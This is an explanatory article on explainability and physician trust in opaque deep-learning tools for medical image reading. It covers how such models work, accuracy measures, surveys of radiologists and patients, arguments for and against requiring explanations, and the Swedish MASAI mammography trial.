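# Will physicians trust diagnostic algorithms that cannot explain themselves? Explainability and acceptance in medical image reading

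## How image-reading algorithms work and why their reasoning is hidden

Image-reading algorithms are computer programs that take a medical image, such as an X-ray, a CT scan or a photograph of the skin, and return the name of a disease, a mark on a suspicious spot, or a number for how likely a finding is. Most current ones use deep learning. Programmers collect many images with a known diagnosis, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its output matches those diagnoses, so programmers do not write rules for recognising a disease. The method works well on images, but no person can follow how the resulting program gets from image to result, even with full access to its internal numbers. Such a program is called an opaque model, or black box.

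Most of the products belong to radiology, the specialty that reads X-rays and scans. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, keeps a public list of authorised devices that use AI. Its update of 4 September 2026 has 1,614 entries, with decisions up to 29 June, according to *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, counts 1,230 of the entries (76%) under radiology. The figure of about 1,400 in many press reports of 2026 comes from the FDA's update of 4 March, according to MedTech Dive (2026).

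The count is rough because the list may omit some AI devices and can include others that do not diagnose anything. The FDA warns in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the page that carries the list, that the list is "not a comprehensive resource", because staff find devices mainly by searching public summaries for AI terms. Carey's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* reports that the largest group among the 211 devices added in July 2025 was 58 programs for processing radiological images.

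### From pixels to a flag

Suppose a patient comes in with chest pain, and the X-ray shows a small pneumothorax, which is air that has escaped between the lung and the chest wall. A radiologist recognises it by a thin white line, the edge of the collapsed lung, with no lung vessels beyond it. To the software the X-ray is a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. DenseNet-121, a network design from 2017 that many chest X-ray studies have used, normally takes a grid of 224 by 224, or about 50,000 numbers. (A fine line can nearly vanish at that size. Developers can use a larger grid if they accept more computation.)

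The first layer of the network passes small filters, which are squares of weights, over this grid. At each position, the program multiplies every weight by the pixel under it and adds up the products. For example, a three-by-three filter might have −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. The products cancel over tissue of uniform brightness, so the sum is 0. If the three pixels on the left are dark, with a value of 20, and the three on the right are bright, with a value of 200, the sum is 3 × (200 − 20) = 540. The sums form a new grid that maps where the image has vertical edges with the dark side on the left.

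The first layer of DenseNet-121 has 64 filters, each seven pixels wide, and produces one map per filter. The program then sets negative values to zero, and the next layer runs its own filters over the maps. Successive layers combine edges into curves and textures, and then combine those into patterns that can span much of the chest. Finally, the program reduces the X-ray to 1,024 numbers, each a measure of how strongly some pattern occurs in the image.

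One more weighted sum turns the 1,024 numbers into a single total, z, and a standard formula squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If z is 1.4, the score is 0.80. If the manufacturer has set the threshold at 0.5, the software flags the X-ray for pneumothorax on the radiologist's screen. With a threshold of 0.85, it would not flag the same X-ray. A score of 0.80 can be read as an 80% chance of disease only if someone has checked that about 80% of X-rays with such scores show a pneumothorax.

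Training sets the weights automatically, starting from random values. The program scores an X-ray with a known label, a formula measures how far the score is from the label, and calculus gives the direction in which each weight should move to reduce the error. The procedure adjusts each weight slightly in that direction, then repeats the process with more images, often hundreds of thousands of them.

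### Why the parameters give no reason

DenseNet-121 has about seven million parameters, which are the weights and other numbers set during training. An engineer could print them all, repeat the calculation for this patient, and record every step, close to three billion multiplications. The score would again be 0.80, but no line of the record would correspond to "the edge of the lung has come away from the chest wall."

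The algorithm's reasoning is hidden partly because training only corrects wrong scores. No step ties any of the 1,024 final numbers to a sign named in a radiology textbook. The pattern for a lung edge may be spread over dozens of filters, and a single filter may give high values for a lung edge, a rib border and a plastic tube. People also cannot read the weights one at a time, like the items on a clinical checklist that gives two points for fever and one for age. Because the program sets negative values to zero at each layer, the effect of any one weight depends on the rest of the image and on millions of other weights.

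In a survey of 46 radiologists and trainees at one university's hospitals, 44 said that they explain a diagnosis to colleagues by pointing to important imaging features (Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*). A model's list of parameters contains no such features. Commercial secrecy is a separate obstacle, since a model would be just as opaque if the company published every parameter.

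### Measuring how well a tool performs

Researchers can still measure how often an opaque model is right. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises sensitivity but lowers specificity.

A physician looking at a flag needs a different number: of the patients the tool flags, how many have the disease? This is the positive predictive value, and it depends on how common the disease is. With sensitivity *se*, specificity *sp* and a share *p* of patients who have the disease,

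positive predictive value = (se × p) / (se × p + (1 − sp) × (1 − p))

SimonMed (2026), an American chain of imaging centres, announced that a commercial chest X-ray tool had a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 87.9% on 61,418 images. SimonMed is a customer of the tool's manufacturer, and its chief medical officer was the study's senior author. The table shows the effect by applying these two figures to 10,000 patients, at disease rates chosen for illustration.

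| Patients with the disease | Correct flags | False flags | Missed cases | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 967 | 1,089 | 33 | 47% |
| 1% | 97 | 1,198 | 3 | 7.5% |

Nearly half of the tool's flags are correct in one clinic, but only about one in thirteen are correct in another. In both clinics, more than 99% of unflagged patients are free of the disease, a share called the negative predictive value. A physician who overrules most of the flags in the second clinic may be using the tool sensibly.

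Sensitivity and specificity can vary between sites because scanners, patients and recording habits differ. External validation checks for this by testing a model on patients from places that supplied none of its training data. In November SimonMed (2026) described a model that drafts chest X-ray reports, developed on more than five million images with their reports. On patients from SimonMed's own centres, the model found 62.6% of lung nodules before further training on local images and 80.8% afterwards. Specificity fell modestly, so part of the gain may come from a lower threshold for reporting nodules.

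An algorithm that reads stored images accurately also may not benefit patients, and there is little evidence on whether these devices do. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the devices to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward from the start of the study. Only three devices had studies that measured outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. One cause is that most devices reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) procedure, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, without new clinical trials. According to Mesko, 1,553 of the 1,614 listed devices took this route.

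### What people mean by an explanation

Suppose the radiologist with the pneumothorax flag asks the vendor to explain it. The vendor might describe the network and the images used to train it, but this description covers how the model works in general and is the same for every patient. The vendor might instead quote a sensitivity of 96.7%, which measures performance but does not show what in this X-ray produced the flag. Or the software might display a heat map, a coloured overlay on the regions said to have influenced the result. Of the three, only the heat map is an attempt to show why *this* patient got *this* flag. In the strict sense, an "explanation" is anything shown with a result that is meant to show why the model gave it, which can include similar past cases or a few lines of text.

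People misunderstand each other when they confuse evidence of a tool's performance with explanations of its individual results. A hospital can have excellent performance data but no explanation of any single result, or persuasive overlays on every image from a tool that nobody has tested on its patients.

Ketabi and colleagues divide the technical methods by when the explanation is added. Post hoc methods, which include many heat maps, are separate from the model and explain its result after an opaque model has produced it. Other methods build the explanation into the model during training. The strictest form of this is the interpretable model, in which a person can read the steps that lead to the result.

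### Trust and reliance

When Ketabi and colleagues asked why a model should be explainable, the most common answer was to have confidence and trust in using it. Trust here means a physician's stated or felt willingness to depend on a tool, which a questionnaire can measure. Reliance means whether the physician's final diagnosis follows the tool's advice. Trust and reliance can differ. For example, a radiologist may express doubts about a tool and still go along with nearly every flag at the end of a long shift.

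Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. A common source of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. More trust is not in itself an improvement, because it may reduce under-reliance while increasing over-reliance.

*L'IA non sostituisce i radiologi, ma ne trasforma profondamente il lavoro* (2026), an Italian news article from Assodigitale, reports a practical check suggested by Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at the radiology software company Mosaic Clinical Technologies. If a physician accepts 99 of 100 results from a tool that is 95% accurate, the department should ask whether the physician is delegating too much. With five wrong results in the hundred, the physician must have accepted at least four of them. But accepting exactly 95 results doesn't show that the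 physician caught the errors. The physician might have rejected all five wrong results, or might have accepted them and rejected five correct ones. Telling these apart requires knowing the true diagnosis in each case, and preferably what the physician thought before seeing the tool's advice.

### The jobs a tool can do

The harm over-reliance can do depends on how a department uses the software. In triage, the tool moves urgent images to the front of the queue, and a physician still reads every image. SimonMed's November announcement also covered a triage system for bone X-rays, with data from more than 510,000 images. Between 2022 and 2025, the average time to a report on an X-ray with a fracture fell from about two days to under eight hours. Reports on X-rays without fractures also got faster. Reordering alone cannot speed up every report in a queue, so other changes probably contributed.

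Other tools give advice on the diagnosis itself. A tool used as a second reader shows its findings after the physician has formed an opinion, while a concurrent aid shows them during the reading. The same software can serve either role. A chest X-ray product from DeepHealth, for example, detects and localises lung nodules, pneumothorax and other abnormalities. Hall (2026) reported its FDA clearance in September in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*. Automation bias depends on whether the physician sees the software's marks before or after looking at the image independently.

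Older software highlights a spot for the radiologist to write up, while generative AI processes the entire image and drafts many of the findings for review, according to Palmer (2026) in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*. The FDA has given two such products a breakthrough designation, which speeds up its review but does not authorise them. As of September 2026, Mesko writes, the FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI. Aidoc (2026), which makes one of the two designated products, lists automation bias among the known risks of such drafting and says that clinicians will keep final approval.

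All of these are assistive tools, because a physician makes the diagnosis. An autonomous tool's result stands without a physician reading the image. According to IntuitionLabs, the first autonomous AI diagnostic system was LumineticsCore, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Blake (2026) says in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* that the company Vara gained European certification in September to issue reports on normal breast screening exams without direct review by a radiologist. This is a large claim from a brief trade news item, and it needs to be confirmed against the certificate itself.

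Of the 46 radiologists in the Toronto survey, 43 were interested in using machine learning at work. They most often chose help with workflow management, routine and tedious diagnostic tasks, and flagging urgent findings. Very few chose help with rare or difficult cases, where an explanation of the algorithm's output would be most useful.

### The dispute

Physicians are responsible for the diagnoses they sign, but an opaque model flags a finding without giving a reason they can check against the image. People disagree about how to respond to this. Some hold that physicians need to see the reasoning before they can responsibly depend on a result. Others think proven accuracy is enough, as it is for many drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands. A more practical position is to keep the tools assistive, so that a physician reads every image and can catch errors. Some researchers would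 rather keep opaque models out of diagnosis entirely and have developers build interpretable ones from the start.

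## The view that physicians need to see the reasoning

Supporters of explanation hold that a physician should not depend on a program's diagnosis unless she can see why the program gave it. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, defend a moderate form of this view. They answer seven common criticisms of explainable AI, grant some truth to most of them, and conclude that explanations remain "a useful tool against loss of control", a danger they think clinical testing cannot prevent by itself. (Cinà worked part-time for Pacmed, a medical AI company, during the research.)

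Some ethicists go further and argue that physicians have a duty to avoid opaque models, with two exceptions. A physician may use one if she can confirm its result herself, as a writer can with a spellchecker's suggestion. She may also use one for a desperately ill patient who consents, because that patient has little to lose if nobody can explain the advice.

This view rests on four arguments: a physician can catch a tool's errors only by comparing its reasons with her own, she cannot answer for a diagnosis she cannot justify, she owes her patient reasons, and physicians will not adopt what they do not understand. Someone could accept one of these and reject the rest.

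### Catching the tool's errors

A tool's accuracy figure does not show which of its results are wrong, and a wrong flag looks the same as a right one. A physician who sees only the flag can compare it with her own opinion, but when the two differ, she needs something more to decide which is wrong. Supporters of this view say she needs the tool's reasons as well as her own.

Suppose a radiologist is right about whether an X-ray shows a pneumothorax 90% of the time, the tool is right 95% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Over 1,000 X-rays they disagree on 140. The tool is right in 95 of these cases and the radiologist in 45. If she always follows the tool, 50 diagnoses will be wrong, and if she always ignores it, 100 will be. If she could work out who was right in every disagreement, only 5 errors would remain, on the X-rays that both got wrong. In practice, seeing the tool's reasoning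 would not let her sort the cases so neatly, and the gain would be smaller still if both tend to miss the same faint findings. But she cannot use the tool's track record to sort the cases, because it gives her the same grounds for following the tool in all 140.

A sample screen printed by Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, shows how a reason can expose an error. The program's diagnosis is atelectasis, a loss of air from part of the lung, but the text offered as its explanation describes a small pneumothorax and otherwise clear lungs. A physician who reads both knows that something has gone wrong before she looks at the X-ray. (The paper does not comment on the mismatch.)

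Cinà and colleagues add that physicians already weigh conflicting evidence. A CT scan may show what looks like an infected mass while blood tests show no sign of infection. An explanation would give physicians more evidence to weigh. If it shows that the program treated a worrying laboratory value as harmless, the physician has reason to distrust the prediction for this patient. She can also report the problem, which may affect many other patients.

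One objection is that a physician can check a result without an explanation. If the program reports a collapsed lung, she can look for the thin white line at the lung's edge, and if it is there, it doesn't matter how the program found it. The view already allows for this, since it makes an exception for tools such as spellcheckers, whose output users can check themselves. Supporters reply that checking works only when the physician can see the finding once it is pointed out. If the tool flags a scan on which an experienced radiologist finds nothing, a second look may not settle whether the tool is wrong or has detected something too faint for her to see. These are also the cases in which a very accurate tool could add the most.

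A more damaging objection, which Cinà and colleagues concede, is specific to images. A single pixel has no meaning of its own. When a heat map highlights a kidney, the physician recognises the kidney but cannot know whether the program responded to its shape or to something else in the same region. By contrast, a health record entry such as blood glucose has a clear meaning, so a physician can judge whether it should have counted. The argument that explanations help physicians catch errors is therefore weaker for image reading than for programs that work from laboratory values.

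Physicians may also fail to use the explanations they get. Wagner and Schlippe showed their 33 participants one correct and one false diagnosis with each explanation format, and half trusted the false ones. Even with the format participants liked best, 32% of their own diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false. These figures do not show whether explanations helped or hurt, because that requires experiments comparing accuracy with and without them.

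Cinà and colleagues answer that users need training. They point out that many researchers misunderstand p-values, and nobody takes this as a good argument for giving up significance tests. The comparison is fair as a defence of further research, but a hospital choosing a tool now would still want evidence that trained physicians catch more errors.

### Answering for the diagnosis

Suppose a physician signs a report of pneumothorax, and a surgeon asks why she thinks there is one. By signing, she took responsibility for the diagnosis, which includes giving grounds that a colleague can examine and dispute. If her only ground is that an opaque model flagged it, the surgeon has nothing to examine, and supporters of this view conclude that she should not have signed.

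Many physicians accept responsibility for diagnostic errors involving AI. Heinrichs, Kies and colleagues (2025) surveyed 498 physicians in Germany in 2021 and early 2022 for *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*. About 61% worked in radiology. When a diagnosis involving AI is wrong, 62.7% would hold physicians responsible and 57.2% the manufacturer (respondents could choose both). A lack of transparency concerned 75.7%, and liability for errors concerned 82.5%. The researchers recruited largely through medical societies and mailing lists, and nearly 95% of respondents said they were interested in AI, so the sample probably leaves out many physicians who are indifferent to it.

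Cinà and colleagues worry about whether physicians can justify what they sign, which is a separate matter from how the law divides liability. They fear that physicians could become "mere executors of interventions that are proven to be effective", and that care would lose its human side as a result.

One objection is that a tool's track record is itself a reason to accept its diagnosis. The physician could tell the surgeon that the tool finds 97 of every 100 cases in patients like this one, that few of its flags are false, and that she looked at the X-ray and saw nothing to contradict it. People in many occupations justify their decisions this way. Supporters reply that the record justifies using the tool but does not distinguish this diagnosis from any other, since she would give the surgeon the same answer whether the flag was correct or false.

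The reply is somewhat persuasive, but only when the physician has no grounds of her own. With the pneumothorax, she can point to the edge of the lung, whatever the program used. The accountability argument is therefore a reason not to sign results she cannot support from the image or other tests, but it does not rule out every use of an opaque model.

### The double-standard objection

Critics also argue that physicians do not meet the standard that supporters set for software. Reading an image is partly recognition, like knowing a face. An experienced radiologist may sense that an X-ray is abnormal before she can name the abnormality, and the reason she later dictates may not be what she first noticed. Physicians also prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers still cannot say why lithium steadies mood.

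*Patients' Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics* (Karger, 2026) reports on seven focus groups with 34 patients in Germany. One participant asked why people demand 98 or 99% accuracy from technology when humans make so many errors, and admitted to having no answer.

One reply is that a physician who prescribes lithium knows why she chose it for this patient. She knows who took part in the trials and how many improved, and she can compare her patient with them. With an opaque model, she does not know which facts about the patient affected its output. This reply is weaker than it looks, because a good validation study also shows who the patients were and how often the tool was right, and the lithium trials do not explain how the drug acts in any one person.

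A better answer, from Cinà and colleagues, is that medicine already demands more understanding of some tools than of others. For example, only specialists may operate an X-ray machine, because it can fail in ways its users need to control. They think AI belongs with such tools, since it can perform worse for some groups of patients, become less reliable when the input data change, or depend on accidental correlations. They add that the lack of an explanation for some drugs is a gap researchers should try to close.

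None of this addresses the claim about visual reasoning. Radiologists may explain a diagnosis by pointing to imaging features, as they told Ketabi and colleagues, but this does not show that the features produced the diagnosis. The best reply is that physicians owe each other a justification, meaning grounds that others can test, and they can give one without an accurate account of their own thinking. A colleague can check the white line on the X-ray whether or not it led the radiologist to the diagnosis.

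But if a justification is enough from a physician, critics can ask why it is not enough from software. A rectangle drawn around the edge of the lung gives the physician something to check, even if the program reached its result in another way. That may be all she needs for accountability, but it is not enough for catching errors, because a program could mark the right spot while relying on something irrelevant elsewhere in the image, and then fail on the next patient. An explanation can reveal this only if it is faithful, meaning that it shows what the model actually used. Supporters can argue for requiring faithfulness from software in particular because its mistakes may be unlike any that a person would make. Physicians share a training and a visual system, so they have some idea of how their colleagues go wrong and can question each other.

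### What a patient is owed

To decide well whether to accept a biopsy, an operation or a drug with serious side effects, patients need to know why their physician recommends it. The American Medical Association's code of ethics gives patients the right to ask questions about their health and have them answered. A physician cannot pass on reasons she does not have, so supporters conclude that a patient cannot give properly informed consent when the recommendation rests on a diagnosis the algorithm cannot explain.

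Explanations may also help treatment work. Some patients deny an upsetting diagnosis because they lack information, and a physician who can explain how she reached it may remove their doubt. There is also some evidence that patients follow a treatment better when their physician has answered all their questions. Apart from these benefits, supporters see giving patients an informative answer as a matter of respect.

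The best evidence on the other side comes from members of the public. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries held in England in February 2019. Each jury had 18 people, roughly representative of the population, who heard expert witnesses and deliberated for five days. They compared three systems: one that gave full explanations but was less accurate than human experts, one that matched the experts and gave partial explanations, and a deep-learning system that was more accurate than the experts but gave no explanations. The jurors voted on which system an organisation should use in four situations.

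| Situation | Full explanation, less accurate than experts | Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | No explanation, more accurate than experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Job recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the two medical situations, 86% and 92% of jurors chose the system that did not explain itself. Jurors in Coventry said of a kidney match, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". The same people wanted much more explanation in criminal justice, so they were not indifferent to reasons in general.

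The votes depend on the choice the organisers offered. They picked accuracy levels that made the options clear but did not necessarily reflect real systems. Jurors also took it as given that more explanation means less accuracy, which is disputed. Even in the kidney case, 13 of the 36 thought it at least fairly important for a person to receive an explanation.

Patients in Karger's focus groups, who did not have to vote, were more divided. About half did not mind an opaque model as long as its performance was proven. About as many wanted someone to be able to reconstruct how the program reached its result, so that people could clarify mistakes and assign responsibility. All but three would choose a radiology practice that uses AI if they might be seriously ill, provided that physicians made the final diagnosis. Many wanted the physician to assess the images independently and feared that she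 would simply approve the program's result. The participants were well educated and liked technology, and some were recruited through patient organisations, so other patients may be warier.

In 2024, 159 people in Michigan took part in online deliberations lasting five and a half hours. Ryan, Sielaff and colleagues (2026), in *Community perspectives on health AI*, report that participants wanted to know when and how AI is used in their care and how decisions are made. The discussion questions covered participants' hopes, their concerns and the information they wanted. They did not cover a trade-off between explanation and accuracy, which may be why the result looks so different from the juries' votes.

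Supporters can reply to the juries that each patient consents individually. Even if 31 of 36 people would give up an explanation of a stroke diagnosis, the other five are still entitled to one. That seems right, but it leaves open what the explanation should contain. A patient with a suspected lung tumour will probably ask what the scan shows, how sure the physician is and what the alternatives are. A physician who can see the tumour can answer without knowing how the program works. If she can't see it, she could tell the patient that the program has flagged something she does not see, that nobody can explain why, and that the patient may decide whether to have more tests. This is honest, though it gives the patient much less information.

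### Whether physicians will use what they do not understand

Supporters of the adoption argument expect that physicians will not use tools they do not understand, and even a very accurate tool does not help patients if physicians do not use it. Unlike the arguments about duty, this argument depends on a prediction, and surveys are the usual evidence for it.

Wagner and Schlippe surveyed 33 people, of whom 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis, and 64% agreed strongly. Wagner and Schlippe call the participants physicians, but 15% were medical students, and only 12% worked in radiology. Most had little or no experience with AI-based diagnosis. They rated eight explanation formats, and a diagnosis with no explanation, from 1 to 5. The table gives some of the average scores.

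| What came with the diagnosis | Understandable | Complete | Speeds up diagnosis | Usable in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Heat map | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| Bounding box | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
| Written report | 3.70 | 3.24 | 3.06 | 3.36 |
| Bounding box and report | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.82 | 3.88 |

A bounding box (a rectangle around the suspected finding) combined with a written report came first on all four measures, while the heat map scored lower than no explanation on three of them. This format resembles what radiologists already produce when they mark a spot and describe it. It shows where the finding is and what it is called, but not how the program arrived at it. These participants may have wanted a result they could check quickly more than access to the model's reasoning.

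Physicians who send patients to radiology also put transparency first. *Implementation of AI in radiology* (Gotta, Grünewald and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 169 internists, surgeons and general practitioners in Germany. As the main condition for trusting AI, 56.3% chose transparency, 25% chose clear rules on responsibility and liability, and 11.7% chose data protection. But the transparency option covered both explanations of how a system works and disclosure of its training data, so those who chose it did not necessarily want explanations of individual results. The sample included about 37% of the physicians invited. The respondents receive radiology reports but do not normally work with the software that helps produce them.

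In a survey by Ketabi and colleagues, 42 of 46 radiologists and trainees said that explainability is a prerequisite for trust. Most senior radiologists (86%) wanted results in standard radiological terms and scoring systems, such as the BI-RADS categories for breast imaging, but none of the trainees chose this. If a model's result contradicted their own diagnosis, 26 of the 46 said they would study its explanation, and only three would dismiss the result outright.

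The same survey contains the best objection to the adoption argument. Most respondents said that a model that consistently performs as well as radiologists could have a place in their work even without explainability. When they judge a model's output, they consider its performance first, then its confidence, and then the quality of its explanations. Many of the people who call explanations important on a questionnaire seem willing to do without them if a tool works.

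Other research on trust also gives understanding a smaller role. Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, reviewed 40 studies and sorted the influences on trust into three themes: understanding of the system, users' characteristics and experience, and the tool's usefulness. One of the 40 papers, from Australia, is titled *Explainability does not improve biochemistry staff trust in artificial intelligence-based decision support*. The studies are hard to combine because only 15 defined trust and no two used the same definition. Heinrichs and colleagues found that physicians who were more familiar with AI were more enthusiastic and less sceptical about it. Using the tools may win physicians over without any explanation, but it is equally possible that enthusiasts seek the tools out.

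All these surveys record what people say about tools that many of them have never used. They cannot show whether a physician will open an explanation during a busy shift, or whether she will follow advice without one. Supporters may answer that it is worrying when physicians adopt an unexplained tool, because they may be trusting it for convenience. Supporters could well be right, but they would be giving up the prediction that physicians will refuse such tools, and the case for explanations would then depend on whether they help physicians notice errors.

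## The view that proven accuracy is enough

Many of the radiologists who ask for explanations would still use a tool that gave none if it consistently performed as well as they do. Some philosophers and researchers think they would be right to do so. In their view, a physician needs good evidence that a tool works on patients like hers, and once she has it, an explanation of how the tool reached its result adds little.

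### Results before theories

Defenders of this view begin by comparing medicine with engineering. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge needs a beam of a certain thickness, and the explanation is useful because engineers know almost all the forces that act on a bridge. Physicians know much less about the body. They often learn that a treatment works long before anyone learns why, as happened with aspirin and lithium. Aristotle noticed that people with experience but no theory can get better results than people who know only the theory.

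Medical theories have also been wrong in ways that hurt patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped early because those taking the supplements were getting lung cancer and dying more often than the comparison group. About half of the drugs that reach the last stage of testing before approval fail there, although their developers usually had a plausible explanation of why they should work.

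Supporters conclude that physicians should judge a diagnostic program as they judge a drug, by testing it. If a hospital picks a less accurate program because people can follow its steps, some patients will get a missed diagnosis or a needless test. Some have called this preference for interpretable programs a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretability against that charge.

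The historical cases are evidence against trusting explanations of why something should happen in the body, but a radiologist who asks why the software flagged an X-ray wants to know what in the image it responded to. That question has a true answer, even if it is hard to find, and the failure of a theory about breast cancer doesn't tell us whether the answer would help her. The cases do show that a convincing reason can be false, so nobody should accept an explanation in place of a test.

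The two sides also disagree about a program that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. People who want readable models often cite this case as a warning, since a hospital that trusted the score might treat asthmatic patients as low priority. Defenders of testing answer that the prediction was correct for patients who get the usual care. They say the mistake would be to use the program to decide who gets intensive care, which nobody had tested it for, and that regulators could prevent this by approving programs for specific uses, as they do with drugs. They seem right about the mistake, but someone still has to notice that the two uses differ, and an overall accuracy figure would not have revealed the problem with asthma.

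### Reliability as a reason to believe

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue from reliabilism that a track record justifies belief in a single result. Reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives true results. People believe a thermometer reading on these grounds without knowing how the thermometer works.

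Durán and Jongsma list four kinds of evidence that a program is reliable. Developers can check its answers against known ones and test whether its results reflect something real or a quirk in how they built the model. The program's record in earlier use and the judgement of experts also count. They note that reliability can differ between hospitals. Watson for Oncology, a program that recommends cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital.

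Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations do not remove the need for trust. If a second program produces a heat map to explain the first, the physician has to trust the second program, which may be just as opaque. Someone would have to test whether the heat map shows what the first program used. This is a good argument against accepting post hoc explanations at face value, but it does not apply to interpretable models, which need no second program. Durán and Jongsma are also not entirely consistent. They say that reliabilism does not require transparency, but later call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an opaque program is reliable.

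One argument for this view compares AI with MRI. Physicians use MRI scanners without fully understanding how they work, and are still responsible for what they do with the scans. The comparison works for responsibility, but physicists and engineers do understand the scanner, so they can warn radiologists that a metal implant will distort the image and describe what the distortion looks like. Nobody understands an opaque model well enough to write such warnings from knowledge of its workings, so people have to discover its failures by testing it.

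Durán and Jongsma do not think a reliable result settles what to do. Suppose a program reliably predicts that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous blood infection. Some physicians would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups can accept the prediction, and both want to keep the baby safe. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. They discuss this gap between being justified in believing a result and being justified in acting on it.

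### Testing for what explanations promise

Some researchers in medical AI reach the same conclusion by asking why people want explanations. People usually want to know whether they can trust a tool, whether it is biased and when it fails, and validation is a more direct way to find out. To learn whether a chest X-ray program misses more disease in women than in men, for example, a hospital can count the misses in each group, which it could not do from heat maps alone.

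Critics of post hoc explanations add that these explanations can do harm. Many such methods build a simple model that approximates the opaque one and present the simple model's workings as the explanation. The two models may give the same result for most patients but calculate it differently. A physician who reads the explanation then feels she understands the program when she understands only the approximation, and she may trust the result more than she should.

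*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, replies that an approximation can still be useful because it can give users a working sense of how the system behaves, make physicians and software more accurate together, and help physicians justify their decisions. Experiments are needed to establish whether it does, including tests of whether heat maps are faithful. The critics also tend to overlook a limit of counting misses, which is that a hospital can compare groups only if someone has thought of the groups and recorded who belongs to them.

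### A randomised trial of an unexplained tool

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, is the best example of the proof this view demands. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to reading with Transpara, a commercial deep-learning program. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure and the cancers found.

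Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each examination that scored 10, and one read each of the others. The radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the program could also mark suspicious spots and give each a number from 1 to 98. Radiologists were supposed to read the images before switching the marks on. The program flagged roughly the top 1% of examinations as extra high risk, and the researchers told radiologists to recall these women for more tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. The marks showed where to look, but the program provided no reasons for its marks or scores.

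*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the main result in January, the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that are found before the next screening or within two years. The table combines the two papers.

| | Reading with AI | Standard double reading |
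|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found by screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| False alarms among those recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

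Radiologists using the program found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The researchers aimed to show that the AI group would have at most 20% more interval cancers than the other group. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore met its target but did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* also calls the reduction nonsignificant, though it says AI-supported reading has a future.

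The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference of only about 11, although screening with AI found 76 more cancers. Screening might have caught many of the remaining 65 in the next round. Chance could account for some, and others might never have made the woman ill. Finding a harmless cancer raises the measured sensitivity as much as finding a deadly one, so if many of the extra cancers were harmless, the rise from 73.8% to 80.5% overstates the benefit. It is fairly reassuring that 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive and that each group had three low-grade in situ cancers (early growths that have not spread into surrounding tissue). However, 33 of the extra invasive cancers were of the lowest grade.

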